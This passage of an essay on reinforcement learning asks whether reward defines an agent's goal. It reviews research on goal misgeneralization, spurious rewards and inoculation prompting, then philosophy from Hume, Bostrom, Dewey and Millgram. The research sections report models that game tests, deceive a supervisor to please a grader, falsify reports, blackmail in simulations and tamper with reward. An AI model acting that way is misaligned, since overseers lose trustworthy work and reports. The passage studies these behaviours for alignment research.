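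A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the coin mattered little. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

Changing the training levels corrected this behavior without changing the reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that the agent learned to find coins anywhere when coins were spread over the last fifth of each training level. So the same reward function can produce different learned goals, depending on which situations the agent meets in training.

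In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent received reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. It had come to treat keys, which were only a means to reward, as something like a goal. The same thing happens when a program learns a reward function from human choices and mistakes value for reward, but here the reward function was correct and the change took place in the agent.

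It is less clear that the CoinRun agent had a goal in any rich sense. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent whenever some reward function explains its behaviour better than an undirected policy does. An agent that ran right only out of habit could pass this test.

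Their agent also had one part that chose actions and another that estimated value (expected future reward), and the two were inconsistent. The value estimates were highest beside the end wall, with or without a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though its value estimate fell as it did. So the agent's predictions of reward didn't describe its goal either.

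The agent had stopped learning before the test. If it had kept learning, it would have received no reward at the wall and would probably have changed its behavior eventually. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about agents that keep learning. The result still matters for the many systems whose developers stop training before release, and for any agent whose first mistake does serious harm.

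### Rewards that contain no information

If someone assigns rewards by tossing a coin, every policy is optimal, just as when every reward is the same. Training on coin-toss rewards can still change a model a lot.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

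| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct more often than the rest, even though it couldn't run the code. After training with any of these spurious rewards, it used code about 90% of the time or more. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" also produced a gain of 15 points, without any training. Llama and OLMo models, which didn't already use code in a way that helped, mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

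It is harder to see why random rewards would strengthen a habit. The training method, GRPO, rates each response relative to others for the same problem, so random rewards produce positive and negative ratings that cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from clipping, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, while a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. The limit therefore favours what the model already tends to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

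Chen and colleagues dispute this. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach the model anything useful, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that a strong model benefits because most of its responses are correct, so random rewards go to fewer wrong ones.

Other critics doubt that the model's mathematical ability improved much. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to the model getting used to the test's format, and suggests that it remembered the problems from its original training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first part of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao and colleagues themselves warn in the 2026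 version of their abstract that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvement in ability.

Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of the same OLMo model, saved at slightly different points in its original training. Both versions learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. In one comparison, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, though the results varied widely between runs.

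The cause of the gains is still in dispute, but all these explanations attribute them to something already in the model before this training. A reward assigned by coin toss cannot supply a goal, so what the model learned to do must have come from elsewhere. This is good evidence against inferring a model's aims from its reward function. Correct rewards still worked for more models and held up better on new problems, so the result is weak support for the claim that the choice of reward doesn't matter.

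### The same reward with different instructions

A policy-gradient update makes a response more likely given a particular prompt. A model rewarded for cheating when the prompt permits it may therefore learn something different from one given the same reward for the same cheating without permission.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models rewarded for cheating on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. When an instruction during training described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

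Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with a Llama model. They gave it coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by a trick such as ending the program before the tests ran. Without permission to cheat, the model learned these tricks and also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated workplaces. In other runs, they added an instruction such as "Your only goal is to pass the tests" and called the cheating acceptable. The models in these runs also cheated, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

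Azarbal and colleagues test a related method in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). They have a model write responses under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then train it on those responses as if the instructions had permitted misbehaviour. The reward stays the same, but the model learns to behave well even when it has permission not to. This reduced flattery, code written to satisfy incorrect tests, and other faults.

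A model trained under a permissive instruction can also learn behavior that largely depends on that instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly all the time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

These methods do not always work. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that it protects only partly against reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend). But when the methods do work, the reward function cannot explain the difference in behaviour, because it was the same with and without them.

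### Measuring reward-seeking

The CoinRun agent and the models trained on coin tosses did not need any knowledge of their rewards. But modern language models learn from their original training data what reinforcement learning is and how graders work. A model can therefore learn to predict what the grader will score highly and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one whose goal is what the developers want.

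*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

They start with two copies of a model. They train one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they swap the two preferences. Neither set of documents shows an AI acting on them. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

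(rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (rate of the same style when users prefer it and the grader does not)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because, in earlier tests with documents about only one party, models inferred that others would want the same thing. A model that followed the grader's preference might therefore have been trying to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

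To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a capabilities-only training run with no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. The models' choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little.

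Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
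|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the main change was the drop to 9% when it believed the grader would reward keeping the promise. In some cases its written reasoning included the leadership's wish for honesty, a prediction of what the grader would do, and a decision to deceive. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

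Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. For one coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a broader tendency to please the grader as well as a particular trick.

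The study has several limits, most of them stated in the paper. The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. A model might care more about some party the researchers did not include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. The documents about one party may have been more convincing than those about another, although that would not explain why the same documents had more effect as training went on. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

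The method also assumes that models truly believe the documents, which Jose and Stastny give reason to doubt. They used the same technique to teach a model that cheating in training is acceptable. The model defended this view when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than models without the documents. The technique did work as expected when it created a new association instead of overriding an old one. An invented preference for double quotation marks is closer to a new association, so the results on coding style may be more reliable than those on honesty.

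Other evidence suggests that recent models do represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between training tasks that are easier and harder to cheat on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

The claim that the reward defines the goal fits the late version of o3 better than it fits the CoinRun agent. This is a problem for o3's developers, who wanted reward to teach the model to program well and behave honestly, and to value those things rather than the score. A model that is honest only because a grader rewards honesty has no reason to stay honest when it thinks nobody is grading.

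### Wanting the outcome or the signal

A model that follows its grader could have any of several goals. On a coding task, its goal might be to pass the tests, to get the grader's approval, or to make the number that records its reward as high as possible. Normally, the same actions achieve all three. But if the model can change the number directly, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates it, it can raise the number without achieving the other two goals. Researchers call this reward tampering.

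Sutton and Barto define the calculation of reward as outside the agent's control, which rules out tampering. But a real agent runs on a computer, and its reward is also stored on a computer. If the agent can change what is stored there, "reward" can mean either the rule the designer wrote or the number the agent receives. Under the designer's rule, an agent that tampers still gets no credit for a program that doesn't work. An agent that maximizes the number has solved the mathematical problem as stated, even though it has made the designer's rule irrelevant.

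Turner uses this distinction to answer people who think widespread reward hacking has refuted him. He points out that the term covers both finding unintended solutions to a task and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended solution, which does not show that it cares about the reward itself. The same is true of the cheating that the evaluator METR found in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid code in its submissions to learn about secret tests.

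Turner's best evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. They then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits his view that trained systems rarely care about the reward signal, but the low rate could also reflect caution or a failure to notice the opportunity. The experiment also shows that a model can tamper with its reward function without being directly trained to do so.

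Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He used to think that an agent would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was, as children come to love their friends before they hear about dopamine. But language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

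Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot settle this, because it counts a model as reward-seeking for following the grader, whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to avoid having its other goals changed. Under Turner's prediction, a model counts as a reward optimizer only if it chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in many different settings, and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 models broke promises to satisfy the grader, but that experiment gave them no way to change the score directly.

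## Whether an ultimate goal can be mistaken

On one reading of Sutton's remark, no fact makes one reward function right and another wrong. The way agents learn seems to support this. In the snack example, an agent that underestimates state B will raise its estimate once it has gone there and finished. But if it gets a reward of 10 for finishing, no amount of experience will teach it that 10 is too much. Someone could turn this into an argument about goals in general:

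1. Learning corrects an agent's values against experience.
2. Nothing in the learning process corrects its reward.
3. The reward is the agent's ultimate goal.
4. So an ultimate goal can be neither correct nor mistaken.

Steps 1 and 2 are formal. In the TD update, the value estimate is on the left of the arrow, where learning changes it, and the reward appears only on the right. Designers revise reward functions, and evolution revises those of animals, but both happen outside the agent's learning. Even an agent that selects its own goals uses a standard it did not select. Step 3 interprets the formalism, and step 4 is a philosophical claim.

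Sutton came close to this argument when he told Patel why he thinks language models lack real knowledge. He said that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, so there has to be a truth to check it against. A prediction can be checked against what happens next, and a belief about what to do can be checked against the reward that the action brings. His account includes nothing to check the reward itself against.

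### Is reward what we ultimately want?

Step 3 is doubtful for trained agents, which may pursue something other than their reward. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire would support it for people and animals. According to Tan's *Can machines have desires?*, Schroeder holds that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. A creature treats something as a reward if representing it as happening tends to contribute to a learning signal in the creature. In mammals, dopamine carries that signal.

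Tan argues against the more familiar theories, which define desire by action or by pleasure. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "Weather Watchers", creatures that cannot move but hope for sunshine and dread storms. They seem to want sunshine, although they have no tendency to act to get it. Against the pleasure theory, Tan cites an experiment in which heroin addicts in hospital could earn a dose of morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for as little as 3.75 milligrams, an amount that subjects in a separate study rated as worthless, but they did not do it for salt water.

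In another experiment, researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated their dopamine neurons. The rats' brains became better at processing that tone, unless the researchers had blocked the dopamine receptors in the hearing areas. Tan concludes that reward is fundamentally the learning signal, because that signal explains reward's other effects, including action and pleasure. In the same way, we identify water with H₂O because its chemical structure explains why it is clear and drinkable.

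One objection is that the theory turns some explanations into tautologies. If being rewarded is the same thing as receiving a learning signal, then saying that Greg's raise produced a learning signal because it rewarded him explains nothing. Tan replies that the signal creates only a potential for learning, so reward can still help cause the learning itself.

The TD error raises a harder problem, because it is 0 for juice that a monkey fully expects and positive for an unexpected cue. Yet the monkey presumably still wants the expected juice, and wants the cue only for the sake of the juice. Schroeder's definition covers the expected juice because it requires only a tendency to contribute to the signal, but the cue has that tendency too. To distinguish intrinsic from instrumental desires, the theory has to separate the part of the signal that comes from reward from the part that comes from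 predicted value, and dopamine recordings may look the same whichever part produced them.

*Pleasure and Desire* defends a rival theory, that desiring something means representing it as pleasurable. The morphine experiment is evidence against this theory but isn't decisive, because people can work for something because they expect a pleasure that never comes.

Tan applies Schroeder's theory to programs in which one part chooses actions and another estimates values, and concludes that they can plausibly have desires. The CoinRun agent was a program of this kind. It may not have represented the coin, in which case it did not desire the coin by Schroeder's definition, even though its designers rewarded it for reaching the coin. Once an agent stops learning, it produces no learning signals, so it is unclear whether it still desires anything.

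Sutton discussed the relation between reward and pleasure with Julia Haas, a philosopher of mind at DeepMind, at the 2023 conference session that Taha summarises. They agreed that reward and pleasure can diverge but disagreed about exactly how they are related. Taha's example is an athlete who endures painful training for a later goal. The example is weaker evidence than the morphine experiment, because the pain could be a negative reward that later rewards outweigh.

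Taha also reports a suggestion that "rational intelligence" could lead an agent to set goals that do not immediately maximize reward but serve a longer-term purpose. If that purpose is more reward later, value estimates already account for it. If it is something else, the agent has a standard other than reward, and step 3 is false.

### Hume on reason and the passions

Even if reward is what we ultimately want, step 4 does not follow. A program that checks proofs tests each theorem against a set of axioms and never tests the axioms, but an axiom can still be false. Similarly, an agent that cannot correct its reward would never find a mistake in it, but the reward might still be mistaken. The argument also needs the premise that nothing outside an agent's own wants could make its ultimate goal right or wrong.

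The best-known defence of a premise like this is David Hume's, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argues that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Reasoning from experience shows which causes have which effects, but someone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect has no motive to act on this knowledge. Hume adds that if reason cannot produce an impulse, it cannot oppose one either. He calls reason "the slave of the passions", where "passions" means desires and emotions.

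Hume also argues that a passion cannot be false because, unlike a belief, it does not represent anything and so cannot represent anything wrongly. He says his anger no more refers to something else than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does.

Hume allows that we can call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads us to choose means that will not work. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but he will stop longing for it once someone convinces him that it isn't. Even then, strictly speaking, the mistake is in the belief. If no false belief is involved, he thinks it is not contrary to reason even to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

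Much of this translates easily into reinforcement learning. The longing for the fruit is like a value estimate that is too high, and tasting the fruit would correct it. The liking for delicious things is like the reward, which one bad fruit does not change.

But Hume goes further than Sutton and says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one knows to be the lesser good. Suppose an agent in state A knows that going on is worth 9 but takes the snack, which is worth 5. It has done the wrong thing by Sutton's standard, but by Hume's it has made no mistake of reason.

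The resemblance is not evidence that Hume was right, because a follower of Hume and a believer in objective morality could train the same agent with the same code and agree about every value it learned.

### Intelligence and final goals

Hume's view is related to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A system with far more of this skill than any person might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

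Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible but hard to build.

The thesis is compatible with Hume's view of motivation but does not depend on it. Even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate people without any desire, an agent might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. Its mind might even be so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs and desires.

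The thesis is about which agents could exist, so it does not imply that their goals are beyond criticism. Bostrom illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that the man could still be intelligent, since he may be excellent at planning.

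Reinforcement learning accepts any reward function, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis but does not prove it. In a finite Markov decision process with discounting, every reward function has a best policy. This doesn't guarantee that anyone could build an agent able to find that policy in a world as complicated as ours, or that training would give the agent the intended goal. *Arguing Orthogonality* tries to fill part of this gap. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible as well as possible in theory, and that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

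*The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. Bostrom answers that an agent might plan perfectly but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths fully. This saves the orthogonality thesis by defining intelligence narrowly. His answer is persuasive if understanding morality takes something like sympathy, which a good planner could lack. It is less persuasive if an agent could discover moral truths the way it discovers other facts, because an agent good at discovering facts would then be likely to find them.

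### Ends that change with their means

The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea that we first have an end and then reason only about how to reach it. He developed this position most fully in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates it with a woman who is walking to a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her badly. There also seems to be a hungry bear on the far side. She decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all.

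Dewey says it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out what reaching it will require and what else it will lead to. He points out that the end a person has in mind is only an idea of a future result. Dewey (1964), in an essay reprinted after his death, compares it to someone's idea of a house they plan to build, which is a means of directing the work. People can therefore revise the idea as they learn more, as they can any other tool.

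A follower of Hume will reply that the woman at the ditch has revised only an instrumental goal. Suppose she gets a reward of 10 for reaching the lake and −200 for a bad fall. If a thick log gives her a 1% chance of falling, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9. If a thin log raises the chance to 10%, crossing is worth 9 − 20 = −11, so she should stay where she is. The thinner log changes the value of crossing without changing either reward.

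Dewey concedes part of this. He writes that judgment eventually runs up against "the brute act of holding something dear". The woman takes her dislike of injury for granted while she thinks about the ditch. He adds that she can appraise that dislike too at another time, perhaps because of what happens this time. So we always have to take some likings for granted when we judge other likings, but we may be able to judge any of them at some point.

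He also argues that appraisal can change what people like for its own sake. A man who usually wants cheap, durable clothes needs a suit for job interviews. Thinking about how he will use the suit leads him to give more weight to style, and he comes to like style more than he did. A Humean can say that the man wanted the job all along and that his taste changed as a result. A change of taste is a correction only if the new taste is better in some way.

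Dewey would test an ultimate goal by living by it and seeing whether one values the results. This test can expose many mistakes. Someone who calls wealth an ultimate goal may get rich and find that they value it very little. But the test would not expose a mistake in someone who enjoys other people's suffering, knows all the consequences and still likes the results. Dewey would condemn this enjoyment because it leads to cruelty, and he identifies the good with what people of foresight and wide sympathies would want. A Humean can ask why a person without sympathy should accept that standard. Dewey cannot appeal to a standard outside human practice, and he thinks none is needed.

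His argument is therefore strongest against step 3. If people can revise any of their wants in light of the others, they may have no fixed ultimate goal. A single reward function over a large enough state could still describe all these revisions, but that would not show that they had a fixed goal.

### Pleasure as evidence

Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, starts from the same worry as step 4. If we justify each desire by another desire, we must eventually reach desires with no justification, and these seem arbitrary. He answers that beliefs are in the same position. Someone who opens the refrigerator and sees milk believes there is milk inside without inferring it from anything else. We don't call this belief arbitrary, because it comes from observation.

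He argues that pleasure is the equivalent for desires, an immediate judgment that what one is experiencing is desirable. Like eyesight, it can be wrong, and he mentions drug addiction as a case where something pleasant is not desirable. He also rejects Hume's view that a desire represents nothing. He says that wanting something commits a person to its being desirable, and that it would be hard to believe someone who claimed to want a thing but saw nothing good in it.

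His main example is Michelle, who looked after office plants. She tried to revive a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, to save her company the cost of a replacement. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. She found the work thrilling and decided that her next job should involve caring for living things. Her reason had been purely instrumental at first, but she came to want this kind of work for its own sake.

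Millgram considers the objection that Michelle wanted pleasure from the start and simply found a new way to get it. He compares this to saying that the aim of an investigation is to feel convinced. Someone who is easily persuaded by well-dressed salesmen could acquire many convictions by seeking them out, but the convictions would not last once they noticed what was going on. In the same way, pleasures become hollow if we think they don't reflect anything worth having. Michelle's enjoyment survives reflection because she cares about the trees themselves.

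Millgram does not discuss reinforcement learning, but he treats pleasure as evidence about what is worth wanting. If reward plays the same role in learning, it is also evidence, and it may be bad evidence. An agent could then learn its values perfectly and still be wrong about what is worth wanting, just as someone can calculate correctly from a faulty thermometer's readings. In that case, steps 1 and 2 would be true and step 4 false.

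A Humean can explain Michelle's story differently. A reinforcement learning agent does not usually know its reward function in advance and has to discover what rewards it. Perhaps Michelle would always have found reviving plants rewarding, and she learned this at work. She could have been mistaken about what her ultimate goals were without those goals being mistaken. This account fits her story as well as Millgram's does.

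Pleasure can also be evidence of desirability only if there are facts about what is desirable. We can explain what is wrong with the addict's pleasure without such facts, by pointing to the health, work and friendships he also wants. Millgram could answer that beliefs have the same problem, since we can only check one observation against others. That is a good answer about checking, but there is an accepted account of how milk in a refrigerator causes people to see milk, and no comparable account of how a thing's desirability causes people to enjoy it.

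Another difficulty is that people take pleasure in very different things. Millgram replies that different things are desirable for different people, and that observers sometimes disagree too. For example, he thinks a character in a Pedro Almodóvar film looks like a Picasso, but not everyone sees it. Both points are fair, but if every difference in pleasure could reflect a real difference in what is good for each person, it is hard to tell when anyone's pleasure is wrong.

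### Goals that are wrong for anyone

Moral realists believe there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone wants. On most versions of this view, an agent's goal can be wrong even if the agent was built to maximize it. The philosopher Chris Heathwood describes a related division over where reasons for action come from. Desire-based theories, often called Humean, trace them to what people want, while value-based theories, which he says Parfit, Warren Quinn and Jonathan Dancy defend, trace them to what is worth wanting.

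Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a challenge to Humeans because he has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will come and how bad it will feel. A Humean could answer that he is in conflict with himself. On Monday he accepts agony on Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he desperately wants to undo the choice. This is a real fault, but a realist will say that the man's main mistake is to treat the day of the week as a reason to ignore pain.

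The example of a consistent but cruel agent avoids this complication. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every person it frightens, and 0 otherwise. It plans well, never regrets its choices, and can satisfy all five conditions that Bowling and colleagues place on preferences. A realist can still say that its goal is wrong, and the theory of reinforcement learning neither contradicts nor supports this claim.

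Hume's text suggests a reply, since he says that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On this view, when we call the cruel goal mistaken, we are expressing our own benevolence. Hume never says that we should tolerate such a goal, and we can hate it and try to stop the agent without believing that the agent has made an error. A realist will object that when we condemn cruelty, we also mean that it would still be wrong if we came to enjoy it.

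Sutton and Haas's discussion of moral cognition could give the Humean more support. According to Taha's summary, rewards also govern our sense of right and wrong. People may clear up their litter partly because others approve, for example, and moral judgments differ between societies. Changes in attitudes to the environment or to equality between men and women may reflect a reward system that evolves over time. If rewards can explain all our moral judgments, we may not need to suppose that moral facts exist.

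But rewards can also explain how a child learns to say that seven times eight is 56, since the teacher praises only that answer. This doesn't make arithmetic a matter of reward. A full explanation would include that the teacher praises the answer because it is true. Realists and Humeans disagree about whether the same holds for morality. A realist can say that people came to approve of equality partly because they recognised that inequality was unjust. A Humean has to explain the change without that fact, for instance by what people wanted and how much power they had to get it.
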